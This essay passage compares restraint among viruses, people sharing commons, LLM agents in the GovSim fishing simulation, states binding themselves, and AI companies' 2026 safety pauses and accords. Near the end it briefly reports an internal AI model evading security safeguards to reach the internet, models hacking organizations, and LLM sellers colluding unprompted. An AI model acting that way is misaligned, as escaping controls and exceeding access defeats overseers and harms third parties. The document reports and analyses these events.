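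Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well with only slow viruses produces 300 new ones, a well with only fast viruses produces 100, and a mixed well produces 90 fast and 10 slow. The slow type does much worse than the fast type in every mixed well. But if a share m of each type's wells is mixed, the slow type averages 300(1 − m) + 10m new viruses per well and the fast type averages 100(1 − m) + 90m. The slow type's average is higher as long as m is below 71%, and restricted migration keeps m low. Gauthier's constrained agents similarly gained only if they could recognize each other often enough.

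Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, later traced the difference to the virus's genes. They found that mutations at a single place in the genome were enough to make the virus more competitive and less productive, and that these mutants were more common when migration was unrestricted. Bashey (2007) points out that the viruses in Kerr's experiment were "prudent" only in that they infected fewer hosts, as they were no less harmful to each host they infected.

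Scarcity can also favour restraint without barriers to movement. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an experiment with another virus, lambda, in well-mixed bacteria. Virulent strains did best early in the epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful, but once the infection was widespread, selection favoured strains that lay dormant in their hosts.

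### Restraint for the good of the group

Kerr's result bears on an old dispute in biology. Until the 1960s some biologists, among them Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that animals hold back their breeding to avoid exhausting their food. Yudkowsky explains the difficulty in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare also feed the cubs of foxes that didn't hold back. The gene for restraint spreads only if

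C/B < F

where C is what restraint costs the fox, B is what its neighbours gain, and F is how closely related neighbours are on average. If holding back costs a fox one surviving cub and brings its neighbours four more in total, neighbours must be more closely related than half-siblings.

This condition is hard to meet. In one simulation that Yudkowsky describes, both types survived when each group had 25 members, restraint reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, and fully restrained groups did twice as well as fully selfish ones. When the groups had 50 members, or restraint reduced fitness by 6%, the selfish type took over completely. Selecting directly for small populations doesn't necessarily produce restraint either. When the biologist Michael Wade bred insects from the groups with the fewest adults, the insects evolved to eat each other's eggs and larvae.

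The viruses met the condition because restricted migration kept most of them among close relatives. Kerr's experiment therefore shows that selection can favour restraint, but not that it usually does in nature, where no experimenter controls migration.

Restricted movement may not be enough by itself to produce restraint. Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of bacteria in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*. One strain poisons a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisoner. If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces poisoners, which lets the sensitive strain spread. After many rounds of growth and migration, the resistant strain was least competitive where migration was restricted and all three strains were present. Where it lived alone under equally restricted migration, it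 became more competitive, presumably because no rival could benefit from its rapid growth.

### What talk and fines do

People can also agree to limit their use of a shared resource. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether such agreements work without an outside authority. In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. If the group put X tokens into the shared investment, it earned 18X − X²/4 more than those tokens would have earned in the safe one.

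This gain peaks at 324, with 36 tokens, and disappears at 72. A self-interested player who expects the others to reason in the same way will invest 8 tokens, so the group invests 64 and gets 128, or 40% of what was possible. With 25 tokens each, real groups earned roughly these shares:

| What the group could do | Share of possible gain | Share left after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Only invest | 21% | 21% |
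| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Pay to fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

People who could not talk to each other did worse than the theory of selfish players predicts. Talking helped a lot, even though promises were not binding. Fines alone reduced overuse, but they cost the groups more than the groups gained from the reduction. Groups that chose to have fines did best and rarely needed to impose them, but these groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

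Talking helped groups less when their members could do more damage. Mestelman et al. (2014) report in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* that groups that could talk reached nearly 100% of the best result when members had few tokens and about 60% when they had more.

The shared investment reset each round, so these groups could waste their resource but not destroy it. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports an experiment closer to a real fishery, in which people moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back. Fines again failed to increase the harvest unless people could also talk.

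### Rules that last for centuries

Elinor Ostrom, who received a Nobel prize partly for this work, also studied commons that had lasted for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features that long-lived systems tend to share:

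- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- The government lets users organize.
- Larger systems are built up from smaller ones.

Several of these features make people face consequences sooner when they overuse a resource. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom adds that studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world contradict the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

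These field findings are correlations. A village with enough trust to appoint monitors might have preserved its pasture anyway, and a stable pasture gives people time to develop good rules. Ostrom did compare successes with failures, which is better than studying survivors alone. Smith (2023) had three groups play a version of the board game Catan with a shared resource. The resource nearly always collapsed under the ordinary rules but not when the eight principles were in force. The experiment was tiny, though, and because Smith imposed the principles as rules of the game, it shows only that such rules work when people follow them, not that people will adopt them.

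### Language models that share a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, set the same kind of problem for language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fish stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. One other version uses a pasture instead of a lake, and another uses a river.

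Each agent can safely take 10 tons of fish a month, or 120 in a year. If each takes 12 a month, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then 40, and runs out in the third month, after each agent has caught 32 tons.

In GovSim, many groups emptied the shared resource in the first month and got 20 tons per agent. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs and averaged 66 tons per agent. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded. Restraint was therefore in the agents' own interest, but most of these early models failed to identify it as the better strategy or to coordinate on it.

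Piatti and colleagues then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to established groups of four GPT-4o agents. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 before, a difference that could be due to chance. But the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35, and catches became much less equal. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Asking them what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which the researchers call universalization, also helped, but the benefit may owe little to moral reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the added instruction tells agents the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The agents therefore don't have to calculate the limit themselves. Foresight does seem to matter, since *Bosses, Kings, and the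 Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

GovSim's results date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how today's models would do. Some newer studies make the problem harder. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They can fine members who take too much or expel a member. In the harshest version, fishing can't support all five agents. Agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but almost never passed them.

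That version also shows why a collapse can be hard to interpret, since it indicates a lack of restraint only if restraint could have prevented it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore calculates whether a central planner could have sustained the resource, and compares the agents' use with that benchmark.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a formula that shows how many unrestrained users a resource can tolerate. A restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, an unrestrained one takes a whole share, and what is left regrows. If each player's share of a full forest is 100 trees, the formula gives these long-run results:

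| Restrained players | Trees per player before each harvest | Restrained player takes | Unrestrained player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | – |
| 90% | 86 | 43 | 86 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 31 | 62.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Two thirds or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restrained users can survive alongside a minority of unrestrained ones, but always with half the harvest. Each restrained user is tempted to join the minority, so the mixture is unlikely to last unless something stops users from switching.

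### Beyond the closed experiment

In all these settings, restraint lasted longer when overuse soon hurt whoever was responsible. Migration barriers made this happen among the viruses, as did angry neighbours and fines among people. The language models' lake could die within weeks, but a fast consequence doesn't deter an agent that fails to foresee it. Viruses needed no foresight, because selection removed the lineages that ran out of hosts. A slow virus was still outcompeted in a well full of fast ones, so restraint benefited its relatives rather than the virus itself.

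The experiments mostly prevented users from leaving. Real fishing fleets can strip one coast and sail to the next, much like Kerr's viruses when migration was unrestricted. Owners can also move their money, so even a sole owner may profit from wiping out a slow-growing species, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973. If a whale population can grow by 5% a year and other investments earn 10%, an owner who can catch the whales cheaply makes the most money by killing them all and investing the proceeds.

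A closed experiment also leaves out everyone who doesn't take part. Restraint among fishermen preserves fish for later buyers, but when rival firms agree to sell less, their customers pay more. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites studies in which language models acting as sellers colluded or divided up a market without being explicitly told to. Firms gain from restraint for the same reason that fishermen do, and their restraint may last just as long.

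## Institutions that bind themselves

States and companies also pursue goals, and some have operated under limits on their power for far longer than any experiment lasts. But nobody assigned these limits at random, and it is often unclear whether an institution limited itself or others limited it. It also matters whether a limit holds because an outside party enforces it, because the institution fears for its reputation, or because the institution chooses to keep to it.

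### A crown that could not seize wealth

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years, and the Crown didn't repay them until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) lists this as one of four "forced loans" that the Crown raised between 1604 and 1625, all on terms that it later broke.

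A king who can keep his lenders' money is in the same position as the responder in the trust game, because his power discourages people from lending. A good reputation might reassure them, but North and Weingast argue that it fails in wartime, when a ruler who may not survive cares little about future loans. Suppose that defaulting gains a king 100 now but costs him 10 a year from next year on. If a pound next year is worth δ to him compared with a pound now, he will repay when

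10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

which requires a δ of at least 0.91. A secure king with a δ of 0.95 would repay. But if a war added a yearly risk of losing the throne of more than about 4%, he would default.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William of Orange displaced James II, and the Crown lost much of its freedom to default. It now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth, to change the terms of its loans. The courts became independent of the king. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans, and it would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying interest. North and Weingast give these figures for what followed:

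| Year | Government debt | Interest on borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term loans only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Holland could borrow at 4% when the English Crown was paying up to 30%. If a lender could safely earn 4% elsewhere and would lose everything in a default, a rate of 30% would just compensate for a 20% chance of default, and a rate of 6.3% for a chance of about 2%. Cheaper loans also let the government borrow more. £140,000 a year covers the interest on £1 million at 14%, or on £4.7 million at 3%.

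North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the government more because it could no longer easily break its promises. The timing is a problem for this view, since the government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan after the Revolution, in 1693. The economic historian Gregory Clark objected in 1996 that the returns on private land and loans showed no break in 1688, and that English property had already been secure for generations. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that the government's interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

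Much of the early borrowing may therefore reflect a wartime government's willingness to pay high rates. But that willingness doesn't explain why lenders supplied nearly £16 million in nine years, when earlier kings had to resort to force or, as in 1672, suspended payments on a debt of just over a million. The figures support the claim that a bound government could borrow more. They give weaker support to the claim that it could soon borrow more cheaply.

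Scholars also disagree about whether anyone designed the change. *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (Murrell, 2009) contrasts North and Weingast's view with Friedrich Hayek's view that the reforms summed up developments already under way. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) attributes the Revolution to the rise of landowners who did not depend on royal favour. If these landowners would have made lending in England safer anyway, the constitution deserves less of the credit.

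In either case, the Crown hardly bound itself. Parliament and its allies imposed most of the limits and had an interest in enforcing them. The king could do less alone, but the state could raise more money and fight longer wars. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, in Works in Progress, credits 1688 with removing vetoes that had held back growth, which is nearly the opposite of restraint.

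Other states limited their kings and did badly. In Poland-Lithuania, the nobles elected the king, and a single member of parliament could block all the laws of a session. Parliament could rarely agree to pay for a large army, and by 1795 the country's neighbours had divided up all its territory. To learn what England's limits contributed, we would need to compare it with a country that had similar wars, trade and wealth but an unlimited crown. Sussman and Yafeh's comparisons with other European borrowers are a rough substitute.

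### Central banks

Many countries have handed control of interest rates to a central bank that the government can't easily overrule, to escape the inflation trap that Kydland and Prescott described. The number of countries that have done this makes comparison easier.

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Inflation since 1955 had averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear connection with growth or unemployment, so the lower inflation did not appear to make either worse.

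The economist Adam Posen replied that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. Others have made the same argument about public opinion, for example in Germany, where people remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. In a hypothetical group of twenty countries, ten hate inflation and keep it at 3%, and ten tolerate it and have 7%. If eight of the first ten and two of the others make their central banks independent, inflation will average 3.8% in the countries with independent banks and 6.2% in the rest, even if independence has no effect.

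A sudden change within one country is harder to explain this way. In May 1997 a new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. The economist Mark Spiegel compared the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected British government bonds, and found that investors' expectations of long-run inflation fell by about half a percentage point. Public attitudes can't have changed that quickly. The result shows that investors expected the new arrangement to lower inflation, but it doesn't show that they were right.

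In a 2024 study, Thomas Drechsel examined the effect of weakening a central bank's independence. He collected records of contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used President Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates to identify political pressure. He estimated that such pressure caused a lasting rise in prices but no rise in output, which is close to what Kydland and Prescott's model predicts.

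A US president may dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve only for cause. In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Supreme Court let her stay in office while it considered the case. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with prosecution, which he called a pretext for influencing interest rates. These events suggest that the law restrains a president who wants lower rates only as long as courts and other officials are willing to defend it.

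In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates. Inflation reached 85% in October 2022. Some of that was due to the worldwide rise in prices, but US inflation peaked at about 9% that year. A government can usually take back a power it has delegated, so the strength of the limit depends on how much opposition there is to removing it.

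### Whom a constitution binds

Elster came to doubt his early comparison of constitutions with Ulysses, because such limits often bind people other than those who set them. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet's military government made the central bank independent in 1989, after voters had rejected him in a referendum and shortly before he handed over power. He had controlled the bank for most of his rule, and its independence mainly constrained his elected successors.

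Those successors may still have benefited. Chilean inflation fell from about 27% in 1990 to about 2% in 1999, although it also fell in many other countries. A limit can therefore help an agent that didn't choose it, though such a limit isn't self-restraint.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that many of them create powers as well as restrict them. Millions of people can't decide anything together until rules establish who votes, how often, and what counts as a result. A parliament that had to renegotiate its procedures before every vote would get little done. Holmes also drew on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist who thought a king could strengthen his rule by accepting limits. For example, a king who respects property gets more cooperation from its owners.

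This argument is most persuasive for rules of procedure. It is weaker for a rule that forbids a particular policy, such as an income tax, because a people can govern itself well without such a ban. The ban might still reassure investors, but that is a reason for it only if the reassurance is worth more than the lost freedom.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected in the late 1990s that the comparison with Ulysses doesn't fit people who later want to change their constitution. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Waldron imagined a woman called Bridget who settles on one religious view after long hesitation, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. When she later asks for it back, she may have found a serious reason to reconsider. Citizens who disagree with their constitution may likewise be thinking as clearly as the people who wrote it. A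 bill of rights also differs from Ulysses' ropes because judges have to interpret it, which transfers decisions to other people.

Most old constitutions bind people who did not write them. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any moment would be dead after about 19 years, and he concluded that constitutions and public debts should expire by then. Madison replied that some debts, such as those that pay for defence, benefit later generations too.

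Under Madison's reply, whether later generations benefit is a question of fact that has to be answered separately for each rule. An old rule that prevents governments from cancelling elections probably still benefits the people living under it, but one that protects the privileges of a dead elite probably doesn't, even if it served the people who wrote it well.

No higher power makes a sovereign people obey its constitution. North and Weingast argue that a constitution must therefore be self-enforcing, so that the main parties have reasons to abide by it after agreeing to it. A government may keep to the limits because it expects officials to disobey unlawful orders, or because it will soon be in opposition and need the same protection. Such restraint is partly choice and partly fear of how others will react, and an observer can seldom separate the two.

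### Victors that hold back

Few other states can enforce limits on one that has just won a major war. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that such a state can still gain by restraining itself, because its advantage won't last forever and ruling by force is expensive. If it joins institutions that make its power more predictable and give weaker states a say, those states have less reason to resist it or form alliances against it. The victor gives up some gains now in return for an order that may outlast its dominance.

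Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and found the most extensive institutions after 1945, when the United States helped create the International Monetary Fund and the NATO alliance. He thought democracies can make more believable promises of restraint, because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which suggests that its members valued it for more than protection from a common enemy.

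But the Soviet threat may explain most of the early consent, since Western Europe needed American protection whether or not the United States restrained itself. Critics such as the political scientist Randall Schweller also doubted that these institutions restrained the United States much. Major decisions at the IMF need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block them alone. Any member can also leave NATO a year after giving notice.

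Restraint among great powers is mostly a matter of choice and reputation. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organizations, and no court or army could prevent it. Whether withdrawing harms the United States depends on how other states respond over decades. There are only a handful of great wars to compare, too few for a reliable estimate of the effect.

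### AI companies in competition

AI developers face a similar choice today, but their rivals are much closer behind. The developers have made safety pledges while competing for customers, investors and staff.

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. A new version dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The original promise was easy to break because Anthropic could rewrite it, like a responder in the trust game who can cancel his own contract.

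A simple game, with invented numbers, shows why a lead matters. Two companies share a market worth 100. If both continue at full speed, each gets 50, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves them both with nothing. If both pause to improve safety, the chance falls to 5%. If only one pauses, the chance is 12.5%, and the company that pauses gets 35 while its rival gets 65. The expected payoffs to one company are:

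| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 47.5 | 30.6 |
| Company continues | 56.9 | 40.0 |

The company gains about 9.4 by continuing, whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both paused. A fine of 10 for continuing would make pausing the better choice, as would extra customers, recruits or goodwill worth 10 to a company that pauses. A company with such a large lead that it would lose no market share by pausing would pause without either incentive, because it would get 43.8 instead of 40 even if its rival continued.

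AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists this incident with similar ones at several developers. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

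In November Anthropic went further, without a new incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival was three months behind, Anthropic gave up about half of its lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, beyond the several dozen already moved.

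Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successors until 14 days after training, so that people have time to study the model first. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company had gone public only eleven days before the announcement.

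No law required these steps, so they were mainly a matter of choice and reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how he thinks restraint can benefit a company. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, whose success also speeds up the whole field.

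This mechanism could supply the extra goodwill in the game above, but the evidence for it comes from an executive with an interest in the conclusion. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards, which is consistent with his view. Whether the pause benefits Anthropic is less clear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company's value had dropped from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion. But UNN notes that the shares had already fallen below their initial price the week before the announcement, so the pause can't explain the whole drop. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had started training in November.

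The industry's main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

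The accord also leaves a lot to the companies, since it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and might gain business from stricter rules, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

In December the signatories agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Deadlines make broken promises easier to see, which gives reputation more influence, but a company that misses one faces no penalty.

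Amodei wants Congress to go further and let authorities block the training or use of models that don't meet safety standards. Such a law would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. In the game above, each company would get 47.5 instead of 40 if a law made both pause, so a company could support the law purely out of self-interest. It might also hope for rules that suit established companies better than new ones, as Elster's critic Seip would have expected.

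An American law would not bind Chinese developers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If the fine of 10 in the game applied to only one company, that company would pause and get 30.6, while its rival would continue and get 56.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 20% to 12.5%, compared with 5% if both paused.
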